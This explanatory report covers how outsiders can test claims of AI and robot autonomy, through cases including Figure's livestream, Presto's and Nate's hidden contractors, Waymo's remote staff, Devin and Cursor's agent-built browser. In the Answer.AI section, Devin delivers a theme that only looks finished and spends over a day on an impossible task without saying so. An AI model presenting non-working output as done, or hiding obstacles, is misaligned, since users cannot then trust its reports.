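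The demonstration began on 13 May, according to Glitchwire. One robot at a time picked up small packages and put them on a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down, while two more waited on chargers. Figure had planned to stop after eight hours but kept going. By 200 hours, the company had counted roughly 249,560 packages, according to Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026). That is one package every 2.9 seconds, close to the three seconds Adcock had quoted, so the figures are at least consistent.

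Figure also had a robot compete against one of its interns for ten hours. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports 12,924 packages for the intern and 12,732 for the robot. This is decent evidence that the robot can match a person's pace on this task, although one intern is a small sample and the totals don't show how many packages each placed correctly.

Some viewers saw a robot touch its head and suspected that a remote operator was adjusting a virtual-reality headset. They had reason to look for this because a Tesla Optimus robot had made a similar gesture five months earlier (Electrek, 2025). Adcock denied any remote control in a Bloomberg interview, carried in The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run* (2026). He said that a robot lifts its left hand out of the way when it turns left for packages, and that viewers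 would see this "every single time".

That last part is useful because anyone with the recording can test it. A checker could find 100 left turns and count how often the hand goes up. Thousand Miles AI argues that a regular pattern would point away from an operator, since people vary their movements and trained software tends to repeat them. If the count matched Adcock's prediction, the gesture would no longer be a reason for suspicion. The count still wouldn't rule out an operator who took over only when a robot got stuck, so the checker should also look at those moments.

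TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* rejects the headset theory and adds that Figure "has no reason to lie". That argument is weak, because investors value Figure at around $40 billion and the company uses demonstrations to win customers. Adcock has also overstated things before. In February 2025 he described a "fleet" of robots already at work for BMW, but a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March a single robot had been practising at the factory during off-hours. This doesn't show that anyone was steering the robots in May 2026, but a buyer should want more evidence because the denial of remote control rests mostly on Adcock's word.

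### What counted as a failure

After 24 hours, Adcock reported "zero failures". Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, watched the same stream and saw packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the belt. Both accounts can be right, because Adcock was evidently not counting misplaced packages as failures.

Adcock didn't count resets either. He explained that when a robot got stuck, its software triggered an automatic reset, and that viewers would occasionally see this. A robot with a hardware or software fault could walk off for maintenance while another took its place. Human Progress quotes a report that the robots completed the 200 hours without a "hardware failure", a narrower claim than "zero failures".

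The most precise definition of failure came from the rules of a prediction market on Struct, which defined it as two minutes in a row in which the package counter did not rise. Anyone can easily check this. However, a robot could have put every package on the belt the wrong way up for 200 hours, or repeatedly stopped for 90 seconds at a time, without failing under this rule.

For a warehouse, the share of packages that the scanner can read is at least as important. The Star reports that Figure had a *goal* of 90% success when the robots turned packages over for scanning. If every package had needed turning and the robots had met that goal exactly, about 25,000 of the 249,560 would have passed the scanner the wrong way up, and someone would have to deal with them. The true number could be higher or lower, but a checker could estimate it by counting the wrongly placed packages in randomly chosen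 ten-minute stretches of the recording.

The swaps need a definition too. The robots worked on four-hour battery cycles, and at least one more joined the original three, so no single robot ran for 200 hours. Swapping out a robot with a low battery is a sensible way to run a warehouse, and Figure did it in full view, but the buyer has to pay for the spares. Rivière and Denain put the price of this model at $130,000, so filling one place on the line with the three robots that began the stream would cost $390,000. Leaving for maintenance is different from leaving to charge, because if an employee repairs or restarts the robot and sends it back, that is an intervention, even though it happens off camera and the belt never stops.

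### What a long uncut stream rules out

A vendor who posts a short clip may have discarded any number of failures. Figure announced its stream in advance and broadcast it continuously, so viewers would have seen any failure during the run. Extending the test from eight hours to 200 doesn't weaken this evidence much, because the original test had already succeeded in public and the rest was also broadcast. OODA Loop reported during the run that Figure would continue until a robot broke down, but Figure stopped without reporting a hardware failure. The 200 hours are therefore a minimum for this run and don't show how long the robots typically last.

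Hidden cuts are also unlikely. Millions of people watched, and the counter kept rising. Viewers named the robots Bob, Frank and Gary, and the robots soon appeared on the stream in name tags, which Figure could hardly have filmed beforehand. Somebody had to put the tags on, so employees had access to the robots during the run.

Video can't show whether someone in another room is operating a robot, unless the robot's movements reveal it. 200 hours of footage are no better than one hour, because operators can work in shifts. Thousand Miles AI suggests that Figure publish a definition of intervention and let an outsider review timestamped logs. Jungco (2026) notes in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* that the results come from Figure's own broadcast, not an independent audit.

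The stream also can't establish Adcock's original claim that Figure "already" did this every day. It shows what happened from 13 May onwards.

### The same robot somewhere else

Walter had asked for an eight-hour shift, but Figure chose the work, the packages and the room. According to Humanoid Guide, investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship told Business Insider that the belt ran in a big circle and kept bringing back the same packages. If so, 249,560 is the number of times the robots handled a package, and there were far fewer different packages. The stream would then be a good test of endurance but wouldn't do much to show whether the robots can cope with packages that are new to them.

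Rivière and Denain have a rule for this. They call success with new objects, places or tasks "transfer", and write that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed". They define each task in advance, then look at reliability, speed compared with a person, cost and other practical constraints, and transfer. From this they place the task in one of five grades:

- **Early research stage:** robots have done only fragments of the task.
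- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability, in a controlled setting.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of work.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, at proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

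Rivière and Denain's review came out three months before the livestream and covered an earlier demonstration by Figure, an uncut hour of package sorting for which the company claimed 95% accuracy. The robot worked about four times slower than an average person, and Figure did not show it handling other types or sizes of package. They graded the task "validated in lab".

The livestream is a big advance on that hour in speed and endurance. By the same definitions, though, it would not raise the task's grade, because the robots were at Figure's own site and the evidence on transfer was no better. Howard similarly found the long run impressive but thought the machines looked more like a "science project" than something ready for a logistics centre, where sorting involves many more jobs than this one.

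Jonathan Hurst, co-founder of the rival company Agility Robotics, was less generous: "Congratulations. We did that two years ago." He meant that customers such as Amazon and GXO were already using Agility's Digit robots. Work for customers is stronger evidence of usefulness than a stream from the vendor's own building, but Hurst is a vendor too, and his statement needs its own claim sheet. A buyer would have to find out whether Digit did the same task, at what speed, and with how much help.

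Rivière and Denain use DYNA Robotics, which makes robots that fold laundry, to show what better evidence can look like. One of its models folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run, with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. This demonstration was much like Figure's. DYNA's robot then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them met the quality standard. Even this is evidence only about towels, and Rivière and Denain did not take it as proof that the robot could fold a family's laundry.

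## Finding out how much of the work people did

Vendors often advertise a run as free of human intervention, but they differ in what they count as intervention. An engineer who wrote the agent's instructions last month and a contractor who secretly did the whole job both helped with the run, but only the contractor's help makes the claim false. It is useful to sort human help into five kinds.

| Kind of help | Example with a refund agent | Can the vendor call the agent autonomous? |
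|---|---|---|
| Set-up | An engineer connects the order database and writes the agent's instructions | Yes, if this happens before the run and serves many tasks |
| Approval | An employee reads each refund and clicks "send" | Only in preparing refunds, because a person still issues them |
| Rescue | An employee corrects a wrong order number | Yes, for the tasks that needed no rescue, if the vendor gives their share |
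| Remote control | An employee operates the payment system on the agent's behalf | No, for as long as the person is in control |
| Replacement | A contractor handles the request, and the reply goes out under the agent's name | No |

These kinds of human work can overlap. An employee who changes the amount before approving a refund is rescuing the agent. The tests Carlini wrote in advance for the C compiler were set-up, but the test harness he built after all 16 agents got stuck was a rescue.

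### Measures to ask for

The most useful figure is the share of tasks that the agent finished with no human action after the start. A buyer can also ask how many times people intervened per task and how many minutes they spent helping for each hour the agent ran.

Operator minutes matter most for cost. If people spend 15 minutes helping for every hour the agent works, one person can support four agents at most, and fewer in practice because two may get stuck at once. The buyer should also compare operator minutes with the time the job takes without an agent. If the agent needs an hour for something an employee does in ten minutes, 15 minutes of help is a loss. Operator minutes should include time spent waiting, because that time is paid too.

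Vendors sometimes report the share of steps automated instead of the share of tasks, which can make an agent look far more independent than it is. Suppose each task has 20 steps and the agent needs help with 5% of all steps. The vendor can truthfully advertise "95% automated". But if each step independently has the same chance of needing help, the agent would complete only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of tasks without help, and people would have to step in on the other 64%. To complete 95% of tasks without help, the agent would have to handle about 99.7% of steps alone.

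In practice, interventions are rarely spread so evenly, and how they are distributed makes a large difference. Each row below describes 1,000 tasks of 20 steps, in which people did 1,000 of the 20,000 steps.

| Where people helped | Steps automated | Human steps per task | Tasks free of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step in every task, such as entering the payment | 95% | 1 | 0% |
| Steps at random | 95% | 1 | 36% |
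| Every step of 50 hard tasks | 95% | 1 | 95% |

An agent in the last row could take over most of a department's work if it recognised the hard tasks and passed them to a person, while an agent in the first row would need someone available to help all day. The average number of interventions doesn't distinguish them either, so the buyer has to ask for the share of whole tasks the agent completed without help.

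### Presto and the people who didn't count

Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors that it had "non-intervention" rates above 95%. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the company counted only help from restaurant staff as intervention, and left out help from its off-site contractors, including those in the Philippines and India.

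Those contractors entered every order in the version that Presto introduced in September 2022. Software turned the customer's speech into text, a contractor read the text and entered the order, and software spoke the confirmation. In January 2023, one executive warned colleagues that Presto was quoting its figure to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Contractors still entered about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023.

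Presto had also quoted rates of 95% to 99% from its largest customer's restaurants, which used another company's technology, relying on data from that company that it had not independently verified. When Presto finally explained its definition in December 2023, it put the average for its own technology at 85%, with 95% or more only at certain restaurants. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to commit no further violations but imposed no fine, after considering Presto's finances and cooperation.

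An intervention rate can also make an agent look worse than it is. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Presto's next chief executive argued that contractors had been stepping in too often, before the software had a chance to finish. He had a product to sell, but his point is sound. A log of interventions records what people did, which may be more than the agent needed. To find out how much help it needed, someone has to let it continue without intervening and check the result.

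Presto then launched a version without the off-site contractors. According to Restaurant Dive, this version hands an order to a restaurant worker when the software can't complete it. If such orders are common, the contractors' work has moved to the restaurant's staff rather than being automated, so the restaurant needs to know how often this happens before it cuts any shifts.

### Nate and the investor's test purchase

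The shopping app Nate was supposed to use AI to buy things from any online shop, filling in the size, address and payment details for the user. In April 2025, the SEC (2025) sued Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, alleging that he raised over $42 million by lying about the app's use of AI. Prosecutors brought criminal charges at the same time. The SEC and prosecutors both allege that workers, mainly in the Philippines, were placing the orders by hand.

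One investor sensibly asked Saniger about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". According to the SEC, he answered that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for Nate's target customers. But he attached conditions, including "if you look at the automation piece only" and an assumption that Nate's users represented the whole world. He therefore gave a rate for an imagined group of users, although the investor had asked about actual orders. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all actual orders manually. An employee later messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

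In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York puts the automation rate at "effectively zero percent". It also alleges that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the rate and told employees the data was a trade secret.

The same investor had sent an employee to try the app, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure purchases succeeded, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that staff could complete those orders promptly. A successful purchase therefore didn't show whether software or a person had made it. A better test would have used several accounts that Nate couldn't connect to an investor, and timed the orders. Saniger had told another investor that orders took ten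 seconds on average, and the SEC says that manual ones would have taken substantially longer.

Nate did automate a significant portion of its orders from autumn 2021, but with bots that worked only on the websites they were built for. The Information reported in 2022, well before the authorities acted, that Nate was using human labour (Fortune, 2025).

Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and no court had ruled on the allegations by 11 June 2026. *The First Real Test* (2026), a client note of that date from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described both cases as in their early stages, with a conference in the criminal case set for 5 November. It also called this the first case about AI claims to investors to head for trial instead of a settlement.

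### Robots with a person at the controls

The usual worry with robots is remote control, also called teleoperation. At Tesla's robotaxi event in October 2024, the company's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people were apparently controlling some of the robots, which Tesla had not advertised. The best evidence is that one robot said, "Today, I'm assisted by a human." The Los Angeles Times reported that Tesla may have used operators because Elon Musk, its chief executive, asked for the robots late in the planning.

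The evidence from December 2025 is weaker. At a Tesla event in Miami called "Autonomy Visualized", an Optimus handing out water knocked some bottles off a table, raised both hands towards its head and fell over backwards. Many viewers thought that an operator had taken off a headset, and viewers later had the same suspicion about Figure's livestream. The gesture fits that explanation well, but software might also have copied the movement from its training, because Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that Tesla has trained its robots using workers in headsets and motion-capture suits. The cause remains unknown. Musk had said in October that an Optimus filmed doing martial arts was "AI, not tele-operated", but that was a different demonstration.

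Teleoperation is much less of a problem when the vendor admits to it. The robotics company 1X opened orders for its home robot, NEO, in October 2025, and told customers that its staff could steer the robot through chores it hadn't learned. In *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, Crowe praises NEO's abilities under remote control but sees a "major gap" between those abilities and the autonomous robot 1X had promised for 2026. Humanoid.guide's *Robotics Summit Report Flags Humanoid Teleoperation Limits* relays a news agency's report that a person standing to the side was steering NEO at a Boston trade event.

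A customer who knows all this can still sensibly buy a NEO, but should ask which chores need an operator, how many hours of operator time the price includes, and what the operator can see inside the home.

### Signs of hidden labour

Someone outside the company can look for signs that people are doing an agent's work. Each sign also has an innocent explanation, and some are absent even when the company does use hidden staff.

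| Sign | What it may suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | Long, uneven delays may mean that a person is working | Agents can be slow too, and trained staff can be quick |
| Working hours | Slow service at night or on one country's holidays may mean that staff are away | Shifts in several countries can cover the whole day, and software slows down when servers are busy |
| Job adverts | The vendor may be hiring people to do the agent's job | Similar adverts recruit people to label training data or handle complaints |
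| Subcontractors | Outsourcing contracts may pay for hidden work | The contractors may provide a service that the vendor sells openly |
| Privacy terms | Permission for staff to see customers' data may mean that they do the tasks | Companies also reserve this right for occasional quality checks |
| Unit costs | Costs that rise with every task may be wages | Computing costs rise with every task as well |

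A fast reply does not prove that software did the work. Presto's contractors entered drive-through orders while customers waited at the speaker.

Low prices don't rule out hidden staff either. Tilda, the invented customer service agent, costs $0.90 per resolved ticket. A contractor who earns $6 an hour and spends five minutes on a ticket costs $0.50, so a vendor could charge Tilda's price, use people for everything and still keep $0.40 per ticket.

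The signs are more persuasive together. If an app slows down on Philippine public holidays and its maker is advertising in Manila for people to complete purchases, a journalist has good reason to ask the company directly about human involvement. The question should be worded to rule out Presto's definition: "On what share of tasks does any person, including a contractor, see or change anything before the task is finished?" It also helps to ask what the agent does when nobody is on duty, because Presto's original system could not have processed any orders in that situation.

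### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company once valued at $1.5 billion, sold custom apps and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha. Soon after it collapsed in May 2025, a story spread that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India. People Matters' *AI fraud* reported that the engineers wrote the code by hand while clients and investors believed an AI was writing it.

The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting. A finance writer with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn repeated it, and then many publications did too. Gergely Orosz's newsletter was one of them, and it published a correction on 12 June after Orosz spoke to former employees.

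According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, about 15 engineers had built a working code generator that used the GPT and Claude models. Builder.ai also had 300 engineers working largely on internal tools, and used between 500 and 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries to build apps for clients. The "700" figure probably came from these outsourced developers. They weren't much of a secret, since Natasha promised in the company's 2021 advertising that "me and my network of geeks" would build the customer's app.

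Orosz adds that the alleged trick would have made no sense in 2024. Customers would have noticed if an "AI" took half an hour to answer, and developers under pressure to reply faster would have used a language model. This is a good argument against people posing as a chatbot or code generator in 2024, but it doesn't apply to the years before language models could write decent code. It also doesn't show how much of each client's app the AI wrote.

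DigiconAsia, however, quotes a former employee as saying that there was "no real AI" and that the assistant was just a chatbot. Both accounts may be true, because Builder.ai used the name Natasha for several products, including a chatbot, and announced the code generator only in December 2023. Orosz's sources described the system in detail, but they had reputations to protect. Although the evidence contradicts the story of 700 people pretending to be software, it does not show that Natasha did most of the work.

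The main accusation against Builder.ai was that it had inflated its sales. Accounts reported by the Financial Times cut its 2024 revenue from an estimated $220 million to about $55 million. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025) reported that Builder.ai and VerSe Innovation, an Indian social media company, had routinely billed each other for roughly equal amounts between 2021 and 2024. VerSe's co-founder called the allegations "baseless and false", according to Storyboard18's *Builder.ai accused of faking millions in sales through Dailyhunt-owner VerSe dealings*. Builder.ai's founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, has denied defrauding investors.

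Laffaz's *India's ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* mentions an American investigation into the collapse but no reported charges from it. Indian authorities filed a criminal complaint against Duggal in April 2026. Crosby (2026) explains in *UK Builder.ai Founder Charged In India Over Siphoned Funds* that the complaint concerns money from a defunct electronics manufacturer, so it does not prove that Natasha, Builder.ai's AI assistant, was fake.

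A debunker can avoid that mistake by filling in a claim sheet for the accusation, with separate rows for "Builder.ai used hundreds of developers", "the developers pretended to be an AI" and "Builder.ai inflated its revenue".

### Waymo's account of its remote staff

*Advice, not control* (2026), by the driverless taxi company Waymo, is one of the more useful accounts of human help. Waymo explains that a car can request information from a remote worker when it needs to. The driving software can accept or reject the worker's advice. Workers don't watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week.

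Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its remote assistance workers had never driven the cars remotely on American roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). It said some workers could prompt a stopped car to move a short way at 2 miles per hour, but had done so only in training. Futurism, citing the company's letter, reports that roughly half of the workers were in the Philippines.

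An outsider can do some checking with these numbers. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff can work at most 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. Assuming the average ride lasts 15 minutes, they could have driven no more than 12% of the rides. So if Waymo's staffing figures are right, its service can't consist mainly of people driving cars remotely.

The figures don't show how many rides needed help. The 1.8 minutes could mean a little advice on every ride or long conversations on a few. Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how many rides needed help, and according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven, including Waymo, refused to say. Markey is a critic of the industry, but the companies did withhold the number. The companies also differed from one another. Tesla, for example, told Markey that its remote staff could take control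 of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

The table above counts Waymo's remote advice as rescue, but the cars can still be called autonomous on rides that don't need it. Advice can still have serious effects. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. The software was able to reject the advice but didn't. A full disclosure would therefore include the share of rides with any human help, the minutes of help per driving hour, and a record of what the workers advised and whether they were right.

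## Repeating a public demonstration

Waymo's staffing figures are useful, but outsiders mostly have to take them on trust. With some agents, a checker can get hold of the agent, or of something it made, and try it out. A replication is an outsider's attempt to get the claimed result again from the same or an equivalent set-up. There are three kinds:

- **Checking the released product.** The tester takes what the agent made and finds out whether it works. For a refund agent, this means looking in the payment system for the refund from the video. The tester doesn't need access to the agent, but learns nothing about how often it succeeds.
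- **Repeating the same task.** The tester gives the agent the task from the demonstration, with the same starting materials. The refund agent gets the same complaint about the broken kettle, preferably several times, in case its first success was a fluke.
- **Trying similar tasks.** The tester gives the agent new tasks of the kind the vendor advertises, such as 50 complaints about other goods. Buyers learn most from this, but the vendor can object that it never promised to handle those particular complaints.

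An agent that fails to handle 50 new complaints may still have handled the one in the video, so a tester should report whether a result comes from repeating the original task or from trying new ones.

### The steps

1. **Save the claim and the materials.** Keep dated copies of the post, the video, its description and any code, because vendors edit them.
2. **Fix the version.** For released code, note the exact entry in the project's history. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can change it overnight, so note the date and any version number.
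3. **Rebuild the starting conditions.** Give the agent the same files, tools, permissions and instructions as in the original.
4. **Set the pass mark before running.** Write down how many attempts there will be and what will count as a success, a failure or an unclear result.
5. **Run the test and keep the log.** Include the attempts that crashed.
6. **Record every departure from the original.** A newer operating system, a reworded instruction or a hint halfway through could each explain a different result.
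7. **Ask the vendor to reply.** Send the log and the exact error messages before publishing. The vendor may spot a missing setting, in which case the tester can run the test again.

Rebuilding the starting conditions is often the hardest step, even for the people who sell the agent. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, says that getting a customer's code into a state where an agent can run and test it is a "perennial problem". Cole Murray, who built a similar open-source system, says that at many companies the instructions for new programmers amount to "Go talk to Bob and get the secrets", meaning passwords and access keys. An agent can't get these from a colleague, so a tester who forgets to provide them may blame the resulting failure on the agent's programming.

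### Devin and the Upwork job

The best-known early check of this kind tested Devin, Cognition's agent. Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that the company had tried giving Devin "real jobs on Upwork and it could do those too!" Upwork is a website where customers hire freelancers. The accompanying video's description included the line "Watch Devin make money taking on messy Upwork tasks!" Devin had a waiting list, so very few people could test it on the same job.

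Carl Brown, a software engineer, instead went through the video frame by frame on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs (2024), and compared it with the customer's advertisement. The customer wanted to use some existing image-recognition models and asked for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS", a computer rented from Amazon. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the advertisement's first sentence, which didn't mention instructions, and told it to "figure it out". Devin wrote code, ran a model and compiled a report.

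The customer had not asked for any of that. The claim that Devin "could do those too" is therefore false for the one job in the video, although Devin might have done what the customer asked if Cognition had given it the actual request.

The video also showed Devin finding and fixing bugs, but the file with the error was one Devin had written itself. Viewers could easily mistake this for repairing the customer's code. Anyone with a saved copy of the customer's project can search for the file's name and confirm that it isn't there. Fixing one's own mistakes is a normal part of programming and a useful ability in an agent, but it is much weaker evidence than finding a bug that a person had missed.

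Brown then reproduced Devin's result in about 36 minutes and posted the uncut recording. He estimated that Devin took at least six hours, possibly more than a day. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that, once he had the right hardware, he only had to "run two commands with the right paths". His run was a good control because it showed that the customer's project still worked and that the job didn't need the code Devin wrote.

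The comparison was less fair as a speed contest. Brown had already studied the video and knew which steps to skip. Devin's hours were elapsed time, which may include waiting, and six hours of unattended computing can cost less than 36 minutes of an engineer's time. 80 Level also reported that Brown had answered "the real question" in about 30 minutes, but he had timed himself repeating Devin's work, not producing the instructions the customer wanted.

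Brown criticized the marketing more harshly than the software. Tangermann, in *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, quotes him as calling Devin's work "kind of impressive", but the promise that viewers would watch it get paid "just a lie". The promise was false, because the video didn't show any payment. Whether it was a lie depends on what the person who wrote the description believed, and 80 Level attributed the affair to human error. Neither 80 Level nor Tangermann reports a reply from Cognition to Brown's points or explains why the company shortened the customer's request.

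### Answer.AI's month with Devin

Cognition (2024) announced on 10 December 2024 that anyone could buy Devin, and Tangermann gives a starting price of $500 a month. Four weeks later, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reported that the research lab Answer.AI had tried Devin on 20 tasks from the lab's own work. Devin failed at 14 and succeeded at 3, and the other 3 were inconclusive.

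One success was copying data from Notion, a note-keeping app, into a Google spreadsheet. This took about an hour, but only a few minutes of a person's time. Another was a tool for tracking the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn, which a team member requested entirely from his phone.

Some failures looked like successes at first. Devin produced a colour theme for a web page that seemed fine until someone tried to change it and found that it did nothing, because all the colours came from the default theme. On another task, a team member spent several hours trying to get Devin's work to function, gave up, and wrote the feature alone in about 90 minutes. Devin also spent more than a day trying to set up several apps in a way that the hosting service, Railway, doesn't support, whereas a good agent would have reported that the task was impossible.

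This trial used similar tasks, so it can't show whether the Upwork video was fair. Its great strength is the published table of all 20 tasks, in which Husain and colleagues give their reasons for each grade, so readers can disagree with them. A reader might count the third success, a set of research notes for a chatbot, as a failure because the code in it was "not 100% correct". That would lower Devin's success rate from 15% to 10%, though 20 tasks are too few for a precise rate.

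Husain and colleagues wondered whether they were using Devin wrong. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, two programming tools that people at Answer.AI help to develop, and Devin had probably seen little code that used them. However, Husain had given it plenty of documentation, and hadn't had the same trouble with Cursor, a code editor in which the programmer directs the AI more closely. The result gave companies with unusual tools of their own more reason to worry than companies with ordinary ones. Nobody can repeat the trial exactly, because the write-up only summarises the instructions and doesn't say which version of Devin was used.

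The result should not have been surprising, given the 13.86% success rate in Cognition's own announcement. The tasks were different, so the similarity between the two rates is a coincidence, but neither is high enough to suggest an engineer who could work alone.

### Devin since then

These results are weak evidence of how Devin performs in December 2026. In the Latent Space interview, Murray dates the big change to December 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI became able to turn a good written specification into a finished code change with very little help. Cognition's review, *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, still described the agent as senior at understanding code but "junior at execution". Between January and March 2026, Devin's share of the commits (saved changes) in Cognition's code rose from 16% to 80%. That figure comes from the vendor and covers work by its employees,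 who know Devin better than anyone else does.

Amplifying (2026), an outside source, tracks Devin's public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone can accept, or "merge". Between 24 August and 18 October 2026, people merged 58,822 of 83,590, or 70.4%. The rate was 60.3% in an earlier eight-week period, from late June to mid-August.

Answer.AI counted every task it started, while Amplifying counts only changes that Devin proposed, so the rise from 15% to 70% doesn't show that Devin became nearly five times better. People can also merge a change without checking that it works. In Amplifying's earlier data, only 4.9% of the merged changes had a recorded review beforehand. Amplifying's count is good evidence that people now accept a lot of Devin's work, but it doesn't show how much of that work was correct.

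### Two descriptions of Cursor's browser

On 14 January 2026, Cursor, the company behind the code editor, published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026), which described an experiment with hundreds of agents working on one project at the same time. Cursor had asked them to build a web browser "from scratch", and it linked to the code. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, also wrote about the browser on X. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that his post had more than 6 million views.

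The two posts made different claims. The quotations from Truell below come from Goldman and from programmers who discussed his words on the forum Hacker News.

| | Blog post | Truell |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Agents made "meaningful progress" | "We built a browser" |
| Does it work? | Not stated | It "kind of works" |
| Size | Over 1 million lines of code in 1,000 files | More than 3 million lines in thousands of files |
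| Origin of the code | "From scratch" | An engine written "from-scratch", with "a custom JS VM" |
| Human help | The agents ran autonomously | None for a week |

A "JS VM" is the part of a browser that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The two sizes may count different files, but neither post explains the difference. A reader in embedding-shape's Hacker News thread thought the blog post was conservative and Truell's claim much plainer. Headlines then changed the claim again. In *Fortune*'s headline, the agents "build and run a web browser for a week", although the agents, not the browser, ran for a week.

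### The build that failed

embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that a programmer tried to compile Cursor's code two days after the announcement, and the attempt failed with 34 errors. The programmer then checked the project's 100 most recent commits and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly. The project's automatic checks had also been failing, and Cursor had not published build instructions or the version behind its screenshots.

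embedding-shapes checked the released product carefully, and published the list of commits tested and every edit to the post. The first draft didn't say how far back the search went, but the edits show that the author added the number later the same day. From the first draft on, the post also proposed that a claimed browser should at least compile and display a basic web page. The author didn't say whether they chose this standard before the test, but it is so low that the timing hardly affects the verdict.

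embedding-shapes went too far in one place, by writing that the browser "seemingly" had never been able to compile. According to *FastRender*, a set of notes on Lin's account named after the browser, the agents made over 30,000 commits. If they spread these evenly over a week, the last 100 cover about 34 minutes. Cursor's video also showed web pages on the screen, so some version had presumably worked, unless Cursor faked the video, and there is no evidence that it did. The search does establish that people who followed Cursor's link that day got something they couldn't run.

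### The builds that worked

Cursor soon added instructions. The programmer Simon Willison followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window, which he described on 19 January in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from some unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own blog was legible, but the browser repeated a closing quotation mark several times. He called the results "very impressive" and said he had not expected anything this capable until 2029.

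Both testers can be right, because they tested different versions. Willison showed that the agents' code could become a working browser. His test doesn't show that the version of 14 January worked, and two fairly simple pages are a small sample of the web. It also doesn't show who repaired the build between the two versions. If an employee did, the browser Willison ran was not quite the product of the agents' week without human intervention.

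Willison (2026) published a 47-minute interview with Lin, the engineer behind the project, in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. The *FastRender* notes relay his account that the project began as a personal experiment, that about 2,000 agents later worked at once, and that nobody intervened after the start. People had done a good deal of work before then. Cursor's *Towards self-driving codebases* explains that a single agent had failed at the job, so the company developed a harness with separate roles for planning, doing and judging the work. The project also included copies of the official web standards for the agents to consult. This preparation is compatible with calling the run autonomous.

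The best defence of the blog post is that it was about coordination. Cursor wanted to know whether hundreds of agents could work on the same code without getting in each other's way, and a buggy browser can be a reasonable test of that. Jonas Nelle, another Cursor engineer, was frank about the browser's quality, telling Goldman he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". This doesn't excuse the missing build instructions, and it is a weaker defence of Truell, who told millions of people that there was a browser.

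### What "from scratch" meant

The Hacker News commenter nindalf opened the file that lists the browser's outside components. It included html5ever, which reads a web page's HTML; cssparser, which reads its style rules; and rquickjs, which runs JavaScript. People had written all three. nindalf concluded that the browser was "just servo", a browser originally built by Mozilla, "but with extra steps". Another commenter called it a "non-functional wrapper" for Servo.

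The list contradicts part of what Truell wrote, because he had included HTML parsing in the from-scratch engine. It also casts doubt on the "custom JS VM", although a project can contain both its own JavaScript engine and a borrowed one. But nindalf's conclusion doesn't follow from the list. html5ever and cssparser come from the Servo project, but rquickjs connects to QuickJS, which is separate. None of the three handles page layout or drawing, which are a large part of what a browser does.

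Willison thought the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine, because the browser had obvious display faults. This is a sensible inference, but a badly connected engine can also produce faults, and the code is better evidence. On a claim sheet, "from scratch" needs a row for each major part of the browser. The claim would be false for reading HTML but could still be true for layout and drawing, and someone would have to read the code for those parts to find out.

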